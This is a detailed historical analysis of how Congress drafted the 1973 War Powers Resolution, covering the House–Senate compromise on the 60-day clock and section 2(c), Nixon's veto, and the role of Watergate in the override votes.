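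In 1970 the report was meant to inform Congress. In 1973 it also started the clock. The Javits bill counted its 30 days from the start of hostilities, but the House counted its 120 days from the date the president submitted a report or should have done so. Dave Martin of Nebraska took the provision for a missing report as a sign that the drafters doubted whether presidents would comply. They were wise to include it, but the wording did not settle who would decide whether a report was due if the president denied it. Zablocki still valued the report most. In *War Powers Resolution: Its Past Record and Future Promise* (1984), an article he approved shortly before he died, he called the reporting requirement "the essential element" of the law.

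The House's time limit was longer than the Senate's but covered more, because it applied to every action that required a report, including some that involved no fighting. A president who sent combat-ready troops to a peaceful country, or substantially enlarged a force already stationed there, would have had to reverse the move after 120 days if Congress had not approved it. The Javits bill did not restrict such movements unless hostilities were imminent.

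Martin spent more of his time on the concurrent resolution. He read out his exchange with Senator Sam Ervin about a similar provision in a bill on impoundment. Ervin had told him that Congress could not give a resolution the effect of law and also exempt it from the president's veto. Peter Frelinghuysen of New Jersey, a Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, agreed and called the provision "a deliberate attempt to bypass" the president.

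Lester Wolff of New York answered that Congress had used concurrent resolutions in this way during the Second World War, for example in the Lend-Lease Act. Frelinghuysen replied that in those laws Congress had lent the president a power and kept the right to take it back, whereas the president's command of troops came from the Constitution. Pierre du Pont of Delaware thought this assumed the very point in dispute, since he believed the power to make war belonged to Congress in the first place. He added that the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution had contained the same kind of provision and that nobody in the House had debated whether it was constitutional.

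Frelinghuysen and Ervin turned out to be better judges of what the Supreme Court would accept. Their doubts also made the 120-day limit more important, because if the courts struck down the concurrent resolution, the limit would be the only provision in the bill that could end a war over the president's objection without a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The case against a list

Zablocki told the House that his committee had been "determined to avoid any approach defining or codifying the war powers of the President". The hearings had persuaded him that the main problem was presidents committing troops overseas without approval or adequate consultation. Invasions and nuclear attacks were less of a problem because everyone agreed that a president could respond to them. The committee also doubted that anyone could accurately draw the boundary between the powers of Congress and the president.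 It wrote of a "'twilight zone' of concurrent authority" between them, a phrase that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

Jonathan Bingham of New York, one of the resolution's cosponsors, gave the clearest argument against the Senate's list. A list had to be either broad or narrow, he said, and both were dangerous. The Javits bill let a president send troops into battle whenever he judged that there was an imminent threat to the United States, or to its forces or citizens anywhere. Bingham thought this could become "a blank check". But if Congress listed narrower circumstances, it might prevent a president from acting in a crisis nobody had foreseen. He had left a list out of his own earlier bill for this reason. David Dennis of Indiana, who opposed the committee's resolution on other grounds, agreed with him about the list. Dennis did not think members were "intelligent enough to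 sit here and foresee all the possible circumstances".

Bingham overstated the breadth of the Javits bill, which allowed only the evacuation of endangered citizens and gave the president no general power to fight for them. His argument about American forces abroad is stronger, because the invasion of Cambodia had shown how easily a president could claim to be forestalling an attack. His warning about a narrow list is less convincing. A president facing an unforeseen crisis could still ask Congress for authority, and the real dispute was over whether Congress could grant it in time.

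Leaving out the list also had a drawback, because H.J. Res. 542 did not define when a president could begin to fight without approval. It left the constitutional authority of both branches as it was, so for the first four months nothing in it would stop a president who believed that he could start a war alone. A short, decisive operation could be over before the limit applied. Under the Javits bill, by contrast, an operation outside the list would have been illegal from its first day.

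### What should happen if Congress does nothing?

Many of the resolution's critics in the House accepted a deadline for Congress but disagreed about what should happen if Congress did not act by then. Stanford Parris of Virginia said that Congress "cannot and probably would not 'clear its throat'" in 120 days unless the law required it to act. He supported H.R. 8898, a bill by Ralph Regula of Ohio that gave the president 24 hours to report and Congress 90 days after that to approve or disapprove. If Congress approved, the president would report again every six months. If it disapproved, the forces would come home as quickly as possible. If it did neither, its inaction would count as approval.

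John Anderson of Illinois had introduced a bill with a 90-day limit and the opposite default, and he supported the committee's version. On July 18, Dennis offered a substitute that required Congress to vote one way or the other.

| Proposal | Time for Congress to act | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| H.J. Res. 542 (Zablocki) | 120 days | The commitment must end |
| H.R. 8066 (Anderson) | 90 days | The president's authority to use the troops ends |
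| H.R. 8898 (Regula) | 90 days | The commitment counts as approved |
| Dennis substitute | 90 days | No stated consequence |

Regula's default would have left Congress worse off than having no law. Under the existing rules, if a president fought without authorization, opponents could say so. Under H.R. 8898, he would have gained authorization by reporting on time and waiting 90 days. Members who wanted to avoid a difficult vote, as John Hart Ely thought they had done since 1950, could have approved a war without voting on it.

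Parris's doubt about Congress's speed was reasonable, but it does not favor one default over the other. If Congress could not decide in 120 days, the committee's resolution might end a necessary operation by accident, just as Regula's bill might continue an unnecessary one. The committee had tried to deal with slowness through its priority rules. Zablocki pointed out that any one of the 535 members could invoke them and bring the question to a vote in both chambers. Those rules could help a slow Congress but were less useful when Congress preferred not to decide, which was when the default mattered most.

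After the opening debate, the House spent three weeks finishing appropriations bills. When it returned to the resolution on July 18, the day of the vote, Zablocki defended the 120-day limit as "a necessary, vital and key provision". The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *War Powers Resolution Legislative History (2)* reproduces his speech. If Congress had to pass a measure to stop a war, he said, the president could veto it and keep the troops fighting against the wishes of the majority. Members had seen this happen with the Cambodia rider in June. With the 120-day limit, the president would need a majority in both chambers to continue the war.

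Frelinghuysen thought this was a bad way to govern. He argued that the resolution's supporters were counting on Congress not to act, and were trying to "goad Congress into action" by threatening a drastic change of policy if it didn't. He thought a decision to abandon a military commitment should come from a vote. Dennis agreed, and spoke of an "inescapable duty" to vote within 90 days. But his substitute had no provision for what would happen if Congress didn't vote. The troops would presumably have stayed where they were, which was already the default.

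Frelinghuysen had a fair point about democratic responsibility, since a deadlock between the chambers could end an operation that most members of one chamber supported. But without a time limit, a war could continue because Congress had not acted, and nobody would have voted for that policy either. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so it seems more natural to require a vote to fight than a vote to stop.

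Parren Mitchell of Maryland answered two other objections to the limit. Some members feared that a president with only four months would attack harder than he otherwise would. Some, often the same members, feared that peace talks would stall until the 120 days were up and the United States had lost its bargaining power. Mitchell thought these fears cancelled each other out, since one assumed a very rapid escalation and the other a very rapid retreat. But both could come true, because the president might hurry while the enemy waited. Mitchell's better answer was that successive presidents had been asking for more time in Vietnam for ten years. He told the House that without the section on congressional action it would be passing "a war courtesy resolution".

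J. Herbert Burke of Florida objected that the resolution would not have kept the country out of Vietnam. If it had been law in August 1964, he argued, Johnson would have asked Congress for authority after the Gulf of Tonkin incident and Congress would have given it. He was very probably right, and the time limit would not have restricted the war in the years that followed, because it stops applying once Congress gives its approval. The limit could have affected the Korean War, for which Truman never asked for approval, and the 1973 bombing of Cambodia, which no longer had congressional approval.

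The House did not adopt Dennis's substitute, and on July 18, 1973, it passed H.J. Res. 542 by 244 votes to 170. Eleven months earlier, a bill that only required consultation and reports had received 344 votes in favor and 13 against. An election had changed the membership in between, and the totals do not show how many opponents found the new resolution too strict and how many too generous to the president. But adding binding provisions had clearly ended the near-unanimous support that existed for reporting alone. The 244 votes were 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

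## How did the 1973 conference keep the clock and drop the binding list?

In July 1973 the Senate and House passed bills that both included a time limit but agreed on little else. The conference committee held five or six long meetings and reported a single text on October 4. In the Senate debate of October 10, the negotiators explained what they had agreed. Edmund Muskie, one of the Senate's negotiators, said he had at first wondered whether anyone could combine "two such seemingly opposite approaches" (Congressional Record, 1973).

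| | Javits bill (S. 440) | Zablocki resolution (H.J. Res. 542) | War Powers Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted uses | Binding, in section 3 | None | A statement of policy in section 2(c) |
| Consultation | No separate duty | Before and during a commitment | Before, "in every possible instance", and regularly afterward |
| Report to Congress | Promptly | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
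| Time limit | 30 days from the start of hostilities | 120 days from the report or its due date | 60 days from the report or its due date |
| Extension | By law, if an attack kept Congress from meeting, or for a safe withdrawal, with no maximum | By law; the limit could not expire while Congress was adjourned | By law, if an attack keeps Congress from meeting, or for a safe withdrawal, up to 30 days |
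| Ending the action early | By a law, which the president could veto | By concurrent resolution | By concurrent resolution |

The House prevailed on most of these points. In the House debate of October 12 (Congressional Record, 1973), Clement Zablocki told members that the new text was "in every important aspect the proposal you supported". He had reason to exaggerate because he was asking for their votes, but only the rules on extension came mainly from the Senate.

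### Sixty days, and thirty more

John Stennis called the 60-day limit a reasonable compromise between the House's 120 days and the Senate's 30, and Zablocki presented it the same way. Sixty is half the House's figure and twice the Senate's, though the average would have been 75. Neither man gave any other reason for the number, and neither did Javits when he took the Senate through the text section by section.

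Zablocki said the House negotiators considered 60 days "ample time" for a president to act in an emergency and for Congress to think the matter over. That explains why they could accept 60, but the same reasoning would support 50 or 80, so the compromise was as arbitrary as the Senate's 30 days. The longer period does have a practical advantage, because the new timetable for debating an authorization takes up the last 30 days before the deadline and would have filled the Senate's entire original limit. None of the three men gave this as a reason, however.

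The additional 30 days came from the exception in the Javits bill for "unavoidable military necessity", which J. William Fulbright had attacked as a gaping loophole. The conference committee kept the condition that the troops must already be on their way out, and limited the exception's length for the first time. It also widened the exception. In the Javits bill, only a president responding to an attack or the threat of one could use it, while the final text covers any fighting subject to the clock.

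Javits said the exception was for troops who were trapped or in heavy combat on the sixtieth day, since nobody would expect them to stop defending themselves. A president could not use it to pursue any other aim. Two senators supported the bill despite their doubts. Charles Mathias of Maryland asked how "military necessity" differed from the other vague claims that presidents had made as commander in chief, and worried that Congress was licensing something it had never licensed before. Walter Huddleston of Kentucky disliked the 60-day limit because he thought doubling the time allowed would more than double the chance of drifting into an unintended war.

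The conference dropped the House's rule that the clock could not run out while Congress was adjourned, because the Senate negotiators thought it would give presidents too much time to act alone. Instead, 30 percent of the members of each chamber can petition their presiding officers to ask the president to call Congress back.

### What happened to the list

The two sides argued longest about the list. Javits told the Senate that the House negotiators had been "absolutely adamant" against what he called an authority test, and that the only bill available was one with a performance test. Under an authority test, the legal limits depend on whether the president had the right to order the operation, while under a performance test they depend on whether American troops are fighting or about to fight. The War Powers Resolution uses a performance test, whereas the Javits bill used an authority test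 and tied its reporting rules and 30-day limit to the list in section 3.

Muskie pointed out that a performance test has the advantage of applying whether or not Congress agrees that the president had authority. The two branches could go on disagreeing about the Constitution, as they had since 1950, while the 60 days ran.

Zablocki preferred it for a different reason. He thought the Senate's definition would give a president "an excuse for preemptive war", and that the president could then claim Congress had approved in advance. Fulbright had dissented from the Javits bill on similar grounds, and he now said the compromise was better than either chamber's bill.

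The Senate negotiators still insisted on some statement of the president's authority, and section 2(c) was the result. Under it, the commander in chief's powers to send forces into hostilities "are exercised only pursuant to" a declaration of war, specific statutory authorization, or a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or possessions, or its armed forces. The Senate's list had also let a president retaliate for an attack on American soil, forestall an imminent attack and rescue citizens abroad. Section 2(c) omits all three, so the final list was narrower than the Senate's, but it was no longer binding.

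Thomas Eagleton, by now an opponent of the bill he had helped to write, questioned Javits about the omission of a rescue clause. He asked whether "only" meant that a president could not save Americans caught in a foreign rebellion. Javits answered that the clause would have needed so many qualifications that the negotiators preferred to leave it out. He said such cases were rare and usually too small to commit the country to war, and that a president in any doubt could come to Congress. Eagleton asked whether "only" then meant "more or less only", and Javits said it meant "only". Eagleton then brought up the Dominican Republic, where Lyndon Johnson had landed troops in 1965 on the ground that Americans were in danger. Javits replied that the landing had not been justified.

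Eagleton had the stronger argument here. The Senate had voted for a rescue clause less than three months earlier, and a section meant to state the limits of a president's power should have included a power that most senators accepted.

### Does section 2(c) bind the president?

Section 2 is headed "Purpose and Policy". In the statement accompanying their report (H. Rept. 93-547), the negotiators wrote of section 2(c) that later sections were "not dependent upon the language of this subsection", unlike those in the Senate bill. Eagleton told the Senate that section 2(c) was "no more binding than a 'whereas' clause in a Kiwanis Club resolution".

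Javits replied that every part of a statute has legal effect, whatever its heading. In his view, the negotiators' statement meant only that section 2(c) did not trigger the clock. The section still gave presidents notice of what Congress thought the Constitution allowed. A president who ignored it might also face challenges to military contracts and conscription, because the military action they supported would be illegal.

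Most of the later evidence favors Eagleton's reading. Koffsky observes that section 2(c) lacks the word "shall", which is in every later section, and has no means of enforcement. The Comptroller General concluded in 1975 that it was only a statement of policy. Muskie conceded in November 1973 that it was not operative, and Javits described the list in 1977 as just "a beginning". Koffsky was writing for the executive branch, which had an interest in a weak section 2(c), but the other three worked for Congress or served in it. *War Powers Act*, in the House's compilation Deschler's Precedents, also infers from the negotiators' statement that the section does not cover every situation in which a president may send troops.

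Koffsky adds that section 2(c) would probably be unconstitutional if it were binding, because Congress cannot take away by statute a power that the Constitution gives the president. This is the executive branch's usual position. It assumes that the president has wider powers than section 2(c) recognizes, which is the point in dispute.

Zablocki came to rely on the section more than Javits did, even though Zablocki's own side had made sure in 1973 that its definition had no operative force. In his 1984 article he called the definition tightly drawn. He objected to a State Department lawyer's 1975 claim that the president had six further powers, including rescuing citizens and carrying out security treaties.

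### What section 8 adds

Under Section 8(d), nothing in the resolution is intended to alter the constitutional authority of Congress or the president, and nothing in it gives the president any authority to enter hostilities that he would not otherwise have had.

The second disclaimer protects Congress, since a president cannot cite the 60 days as permission to fight. The first can help a president who believes the Constitution gives him more power than section 2(c) allows. Jimmy Carter's counsel, Lloyd Cutler, used it this way after the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. He argued that the president had an inherent power to carry out rescues, that section 8(d) left this power intact, and that a duty to consult might endanger its use. Zablocki thought this got the logic backwards, but the sentence is broad enough to encourage such an argument. The two disclaimers leave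 presidents with whatever authority they had before, without settling how much that was.

One part of the Senate's list did keep its binding force. Section 8 kept most of the fourth clause's rules about what did not count as specific statutory authorization, including those on military spending and treaties. Under section 8(a), a law counts only if it specifically authorizes sending troops into hostilities and states that it is meant as authorization under the War Powers Resolution. A president with such a law does not have to stop when the 60-day clock runs out. Without section 8, lawyers could have argued that an ordinary defense budget was enough authorization. A later Congress could still pass a law that disregards these rules.

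The rule on military advisers moved to section 8 as well. When Javits reminded the Senate that Eagleton was responsible for key parts of the section, Eagleton answered that Javits could have it back.

### The clock, step by step

Suppose American forces start fighting abroad at noon on March 1, and Congress has neither declared war nor passed a law authorizing the operation. If Congress stays in session, the resolution produces this timetable.

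| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Forces enter hostilities. The president should have consulted Congress beforehand if possible. |
| March 3 | The written report is due, 48 hours after the fighting began. The 60 days start now unless the president reported earlier. |
| April 2 | Last day to introduce an authorization bill that gets priority over other business. |
| April 18 | If one chamber has passed the bill, the other chamber's committee must report it by this date. |
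| April 28 | If the two chambers passed different versions, the conference committee must report. |
| May 2 | The 60 days end. The president must stop using the forces unless Congress has approved. |
| June 1 | Latest date for the forces to finish a withdrawal, if the president has certified that their safety requires 30 more days. |

The fighting can therefore last 62 days from the first shot, or 92 with the extension. The 60 days run from the date of the report or the date it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president who reported on March 2 would lose a day, and one who reported on March 20, or never, would gain no time. Javits said that any delay would break the law without moving the deadline.

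The priority rules are meant to keep the time limit from expiring before Congress votes. Once a bill reaches the floor of the second chamber, members there must vote on it within three calendar days, according to the Congressional Research Service. But either chamber can set these voting deadlines aside by a recorded vote. David Dennis of Indiana complained that the House might therefore decide between war and peace on a motion to postpone. Paul Findley of Illinois replied that members would still be on record for that vote, and that Congress blocks presidents by inaction every day. Other members shared Dennis's objection. In July the House had come within 11 votes of adopting an amendment by Charles Whalen of Ohio that would have required a yes-or-no vote on committing forces to combat.

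Congress can also act before May 2. Under the final text, reproduced by DocsTeach (1973), Congress can use a concurrent resolution to make the president remove forces "at any time" they are fighting abroad without a declaration of war or specific authorization. Javits told the Senate that Congress could not use this power during the 30-day withdrawal period, but the section contains no such exception.

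Dennis thought the whole provision was incoherent. Like Peter Frelinghuysen before him, he held that Congress could take back only a power it had lent, and the bill's supporters insisted they were lending nothing. Findley answered by distinguishing power from authority. In his view, a president has the power to send troops because the troops obey, but whether he had the authority remains open until Congress decides. This distinction explains why Congress should have a say, but not why its decision should be exempt from the president's veto.

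### Which deployments start the clock?

The example assumes that everyone agrees that hostilities began on March 1. Section 4(a) actually requires a report in three situations:

1. Forces enter hostilities, or a situation in which the circumstances clearly point to imminent hostilities.
2. Forces equipped for combat enter another country's territory, airspace or waters, except for supply, replacement, repair or training.
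3. New arrivals substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already stationed in another country.

Of the three reporting requirements, only the first, section 4(a)(1), starts the clock, whereas all three had done so in the House resolution. Zablocki explained that the Senate negotiators objected to forcing an end to peacetime deployments in a law about war, because this raised further constitutional and practical problems. The objection was sensible, since few members probably wanted reinforcements in West Germany to come home automatically after 60 days because Congress had not acted.

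But the conference committee did not adjust the reporting rules to match. Section 4(a) requires the president to describe the circumstances, the legal authority for the action and its expected scope and duration. It does not require the president to say which of the three situations applies. This had not mattered under the House resolution, because every report had the same consequence. Now a president could report on time without conceding that the clock had started, and several later did.

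The resolution does not define "hostilities" either. In its report, which Koffsky quotes, the House committee explained that it chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict", and that it wanted the word to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear and present danger of fighting. The negotiators left this explanation out of the law, and the executive branch soon adopted a narrower meaning.

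Javits foresaw at least part of the problem. He told the Senate that Congress could treat a report as coming under section 4(a)(1) even if the president disagreed, and expected such a conflict to have "a political resolution". The wording about the date a report was due supports his view, since in principle a president cannot stop the clock by filing the wrong kind of report or none at all. But the resolution gives Congress no procedure for making such a ruling, and the president could veto a law declaring that the clock had started.

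### Eagleton's revolt

Eagleton had worked on war powers legislation for three years, and he called his decision to oppose the compromise one of the most difficult of his time in the Senate. He described the compromise as an "open-ended, blank check for 90 days of warmaking". The Senate's bill had required a president to get approval in advance except in three kinds of emergency. Under the compromise, Eagleton said, a president could send troops anywhere on "a whim or pretext" and report it afterward. He said the Senate had sent its bill to the conference committee and got back "a different baby", and he wanted senators to reject the compromise and start again.

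He argued mainly that Congress might be able to make a calm decision before troops leave, but that members will hesitate to vote against them once they are in the trenches. He asked how Congress would have voted 90 days into the Vietnam War. Even in the summer of 1973, Congress had stopped the bombing of Cambodia only by accepting another 45 days of it.

Barry Goldwater, who believed that presidents already had the powers Eagleton wanted to deny them, read the text the same way. He said the compromise no longer prohibited a president from starting military action, and joked that he could probably vote for it. Eagleton also quoted Alexander Bickel, who had warned the House committee that requiring presidents to report without stating where their authority ends assumes that "there is legal authority out there beyond the Constitution".

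Javits said he would have preferred the Senate's version too, but it could not pass both chambers. He called the difference in practical effect "strictly one of minor degree". A president determined to fight could have called almost anything an emergency under section 3 as well, and as long as the armed forces obeyed him, no statute would have stopped him on the first day. Until then Congress could end a war only by cutting off the money, and senators had tried that for five years without success. As for the blank check, section 8(d) expressly denied the president any new authority.

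Under section 8(d), the resolution does not authorize 60 days of war, which is a good answer to the legal charge. Eagleton also misdescribed the deadline when he asked how Congress would vote to bring the troops out. Congress would vote on whether to keep them there, though the pressure to support soldiers in the field would still affect that vote.

Javits was wrong to call the difference minor. The resolution does not authorize fighting during the first 60 days, but it has no operative rule against it, so its legality depends on the Constitution, which Goldwater and Eagleton read in opposite ways. The Javits bill would have made the 1973 bombing of Cambodia illegal from the first day. Under the compromise, a president who consulted and reported could have continued a similar campaign for two months before the law required him to stop.

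### The votes of October 1973

The debate took place during a war in the Middle East that had begun on October 6. John Tower of Texas thought this was a poor time to restrict the president. Javits replied that a moment of danger was the right time to establish that only Congress and the president together could take the country into a conflict.

The Senate approved the conference report by 75 votes to 20 on October 10, with all of its negotiators in favor. Two of the House's negotiators, both Republicans, had refused to sign it. The House approved it by 238 votes to 122 on October 12, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 382*, although Deschler's Precedents lists 123 votes against.

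In July the House had voted 244 to 170, so support had fallen by six votes and opposition by almost fifty. Many members were absent, however, and the figures do not show how many had changed their minds. The Senate's majority was large enough to override a veto, but the House's was two votes short by Voteview's count and three short by the other. The resolution reached the White House the same day.

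## Why did Nixon veto the resolution, and did Watergate decide the override?

Richard Nixon vetoed the resolution on October 24, 1973, twelve days after it reached the White House and on the last day the Constitution allowed. According to the Congressional Record, Peter Frelinghuysen had told members during the House debate of October 12 that the White House had already assured him of a veto.

### What Nixon objected to

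Nixon called the resolution unconstitutional and dangerous in his veto message, which Teaching American History's *The War Powers Resolution and President Richard Nixon’s Veto* reproduces in full. He objected on constitutional grounds to the 60-day clock and to a provision that let Congress order troops home by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. In his view, both used "a mere legislative act" to remove authority that presidents had properly exercised for almost 200 years. He argued that only a constitutional amendment could do that, and an amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states.

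Nixon also wrote that, had the law been in force, the United States might have been unable to respond as it did in the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Congo rescue of 1964 and the Jordanian crisis of 1970. He said it would also have "seriously impaired" his recent efforts to end the war in the Middle East. He thought the 60-day deadline could prolong a crisis, because an enemy would put off serious talks until the deadline passed, or intensify one, if either side escalated to reach its objectives in time. He also complained that the resolution was vague about when the deadline would apply.

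Nixon was "particularly disturbed" that the president's powers would lapse without any act of Congress. He said the resolution would let every future Congress "handcuff every future President merely by doing nothing and sitting still". He wanted a full debate and a yes-or-no vote from each member. As in earlier years, he was willing to consult Congress and favored a commission to study the subject.

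Nixon's veto message attacked the time limit at length but the list in section 2(c) only indirectly, by complaining that the resolution defined the president's powers. Of the two, only the time limit was binding in the text he vetoed, so the message is good evidence that he objected to an automatic deadline but weak evidence about whether he would have objected less to a binding list.

### How Congress answered

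Congress had already answered the constitutional argument in section 2(b), which restates the Necessary and Proper Clause of Article I. The clause lets Congress make the laws needed to carry out its own powers and those the Constitution gives to any other "department or officer" of the government, including the president. On this view, Congress may regulate by ordinary law how a president uses the armed forces. Deschler's Precedents treats section 2(b) as Congress's answer to Nixon's claim about an amendment.

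However, the Necessary and Proper Clause supports laws for "carrying into execution" a power, and a law that ends a power is hard to describe that way. If the Constitution lets a president keep fighting without Congress's approval after 60 days, the clause probably does not let Congress forbid it. If the Constitution already requires that approval for a longer war, the 60-day limit takes no power from the president and no amendment is necessary. The clause did not settle which reading was correct, so Nixon and his critics still had to argue about it.

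Robert Leggett of California was less respectful. In the House debate of November 7 (Congressional Record, 1973), he counted 13 uses of "Constitution" and related words in the veto message, but no direct quotation from the Constitution itself. He also said that every crisis Nixon cited had ended in well under 60 days. He was wrong about Berlin, where the tension lasted for months, though American troops never fought there.

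Deschler's Precedents suggests that Nixon read section 2(c) as a binding limit. If he did, his examples make more sense, because the section leaves out rescues like the one in the Congo.

The Middle East was a more pressing example. Late in October, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to send troops there, Nixon had put American forces on higher alert. Clement Zablocki told the House that the resolution would not have prevented this, or ship movements in the Mediterranean, because its time limit would apply only if Nixon sent forces into hostilities. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, warned that the law had "a potential of disaster" for the peace effort. When Clarence Long of Maryland asked whether Nixon could have ordered the same alert under the law, Ford did not answer directly. He said that Nixon had achieved a cease-fire without the law, so there was no reason to change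 the rules.

Elford Cederberg of Michigan named an action that the law might have affected, the airlift of arms to Israel. Because somebody might have shot at the transport planes, he thought Nixon would have had to notify Congress before they landed, and that the Soviet Union might then have felt compelled to respond. John Buchanan of Alabama conceded that the law might not have changed what Nixon could do, but thought it might have changed how the Soviets reacted. This was a better argument than Ford's, though nobody could test it. Ogden Reid of New York believed instead that the Soviets would take a joint decision by Congress and the president more seriously than one made by the president alone.

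On October 12, Dante Fascell of Florida, one of the House negotiators, had already answered Nixon's complaint about inaction. He said that passing the resolution was itself affirmative action by Congress, and that when the 60 days ran out, the law would only carry out a decision Congress had already made.

Jonathan Bingham of New York added that Congress could avoid a vote only if the president could not find a single member to introduce a resolution supporting him. He overstated this, since either chamber could set the voting deadlines aside. Bingham also said that Nixon wanted to be free to act whenever just over a third of one chamber supported him, because that was enough to sustain a veto. This was the strongest reply to Nixon's veto message. Nixon asked Congress to vote, but without the time limit a majority vote against a war might not stop it, as his veto of the Cambodia rider had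 shown in June.

### The autumn of 1973

By the time Congress voted on the veto, Nixon's presidency was in serious trouble. The Watergate scandal had begun with a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972, and investigators were trying to obtain Nixon's tape recordings.

| Date in 1973 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Egypt and Syria attack Israel. |
| October 10 | Vice President Spiro Agnew resigns. The Senate approves the conference report on war powers. |
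| October 12 | The House approves it too. Nixon chooses Ford to replace Agnew. |
| October 20 | Nixon has the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, fired. Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigns rather than do it. |
| October 24 | Nixon vetoes the resolution. Late that night, the United States puts its forces on alert. |
| November 6 | Democrats do slightly better than Republicans in state and local elections. |
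| November 7 | The House and then the Senate override the veto. |

Agnew's resignation followed a corruption case separate from Watergate, but it added to the sense of a government in collapse. The firing of Cox did not cause the veto, which the White House had promised eight days earlier. Nixon signed his veto message before the alert, so the alert cannot have been one of the "recent actions" in it, although members on both sides argued as if it were.

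Watergate was hard to ignore in the House on November 7. The debate opened with an announcement about the hearings on Ford's nomination as vice president. Soon after the override vote, Long introduced a resolution calling on Nixon to resign.

### How the votes changed

The House overrode the veto by 284 votes to 135, four more than the 280 needed for a two-thirds majority. The Senate voted 75 to 18, thirteen more than the 62 needed. *How They Voted* (2026), from the history blog Fascinating Politics, gives the party totals for each House vote in 1973.

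| House vote | Yes–no | Share voting yes | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, original resolution | 244–170 | 59% | 171–61 | 73–109 |
| October 12, conference report | 238–122 | 66% | 163–38 | 75–84 |
| November 7, override | 284–135 | 68% | 197–32 | 87–103 |

Most of the increase in support came between July and October 12, before Nixon had Cox fired on October 20. The share in favor then rose by less than two percentage points. Republican support slipped from 47 to 46 percent of those voting, so Republicans did not turn against Nixon in large numbers after the firing. The October figures need some caution because more than 70 members were absent and Agnew had resigned two days before the vote.

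Attendance explains much of the change in the totals. Fifty-nine more members voted on November 7 than on October 12, adding 46 votes in favor and 13 against. Returning absentees alone could have produced those totals, but at least six Democrats who voted no in October must have changed sides or stayed away in November, because the number of Democrats voting no fell from 38 to 32 even though 28 more Democrats took part.

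The real number of switchers was higher. According to Fisher, in *War Powers Resolution (1973)*, fifteen members voted to override after voting against both the House bill and the conference report because they thought both gave the president too much power. Fascinating Politics, drawing on the yearbook *CQ Almanac*, reports that eight members switched, out of eleven opponents of the bill lobbied by Speaker Carl Albert and the liberal organization Americans for Democratic Action. On either count, the switchers decided the result in the House. If just those eight had voted no again, the override would have had 276 votes, four too few.

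### The reasons members gave

Several of the members who switched explained their votes in the debate, and they still had serious complaints about the resolution. Robert Drinan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had voted against it twice because he thought it eroded the powers of the House. He changed his vote because of the veto message, in which he found "incredible claims to powers" that belonged to Congress. Drinan also said peace groups had come to support the resolution. Raoul Berger had phoned to assure him it gave up no powers to the president.

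Elizabeth Holtzman of New York gave a similar reason. She thought Nixon had claimed an unlimited power to begin a war, and that sustaining the veto would lend that claim credence. A later president would also find it hard to argue that the resolution authorized anything, because its supporters had so often said it did not. Holtzman had failed to stop the bombing of Cambodia in court, and she valued a cutoff that did not depend on judges. But she also mentioned the "crisis of confidence" in the government, which brought Watergate into her reasoning.

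Bella Abzug of New York called the vote one of "no confidence in the President's use of power" and hoped it would "accelerate the demand for the impeachment of the President". Fisher writes that others among the fifteen also thought an override would help bring about impeachment, while some were mainly worried about endorsing the veto message.

The alert changed at least one vote. Joseph Maraziti, a New Jersey Republican who had opposed the resolution, said recent events had convinced him that the executive could draw the country into a war between the nuclear powers. He wanted Congress to have some means of stopping it, however imperfect. Garry Brown of Michigan had supported the conference report but voted to sustain the veto. He feared that a president facing a cutoff would use too much force too early, and that a minority in the Senate could filibuster an extension.

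Other liberals still objected that the resolution was too permissive. William Green of Pennsylvania said it would put a congressional "stamp of approval" on operations like the invasion of Cambodia. Bob Eckhardt of Texas said the veto message moved him "far toward the Zablocki position", but Paul Findley's speech in favor of the resolution moved him back.

Fascell and Findley answered these members that no president would veto a law that gave him more power. Ronald Dellums of California, who was voting to sustain a veto for the first time in his career, was not persuaded. He saw no reason to change his mind about the text "just because Mr. Nixon, for his own reasons, also opposes the bill". He accused the members who had switched sides of "symbolic politics" and reminded them that Nixon would not be president forever. Dellums had the stronger argument, because the veto showed only how Nixon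 read the resolution, and a later president might find it more useful.

In the Senate, Thomas Eagleton and Barry Goldwater both supported the veto, Eagleton because he still found the resolution too permissive and Goldwater because he found it too strict. Jacob Javits replied to Eagleton, in Teaching American History's *Debate to Override President Richard Nixon’s Veto of the War Powers Resolution*, that if the override failed, Nixon would keep the unlimited power he already claimed and Congress would lose its one chance to curb it.

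### Was it Watergate?

Republicans who voted to override mostly denied that Watergate had anything to do with it. Findley had worked on war powers for years, and James Martin of North Carolina had promised in his last election campaign to support such a law. William Dickinson of Alabama had voted to sustain all eight of Nixon's earlier vetoes that year. These records make the denials believable. But William Mailliard of California, who led the case for the veto in the House, conceded that Watergate and the previous day's elections "moved votes", according to a summary of that evening's CBS News in Ultimate 70s' *Wednesday November 7, 1973* (1973). He was in a good position to know, although the losing side also had a reason to blame the scandal rather than its own arguments.

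Watergate may have helped Nixon with some members, too. John Ashbrook of Ohio, who voted to override, thought some fellow Republicans might hesitate out of sympathy for the president. James Cleveland of New Hampshire expected "some Watergate votes" but said his was not one of them. Earlier in the year, he had decided not to override a different veto because Democrats had turned the vote into a referendum on the scandal. Dickinson told his Republican colleagues that they would be voting to override if a Democrat were in the White House.

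Watergate did not decide the outcome in the Senate. In April 1972, two months before the break-in, 81 percent of the senators voting supported the stricter Javits bill, the same share that voted to override the veto on November 7, 1973. Four senators switched to support the override after the House had acted, according to Fascinating Politics. A note printed with Fisher's article quotes one of them, Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin, as saying, "I love the Constitution, but I hate Nixon more." But the override would have passed without those four votes, and two Republicans who had supported the conference report switched to oppose it.

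By contrast, the House's huge majorities before the scandal were for bills without a time limit, so they do not show that two-thirds of the House would have overridden a veto to get one. The House first voted on a time limit in July 1973, two days after a former White House aide revealed the existence of Nixon's tapes, and even then the resolution fell well short of two-thirds.

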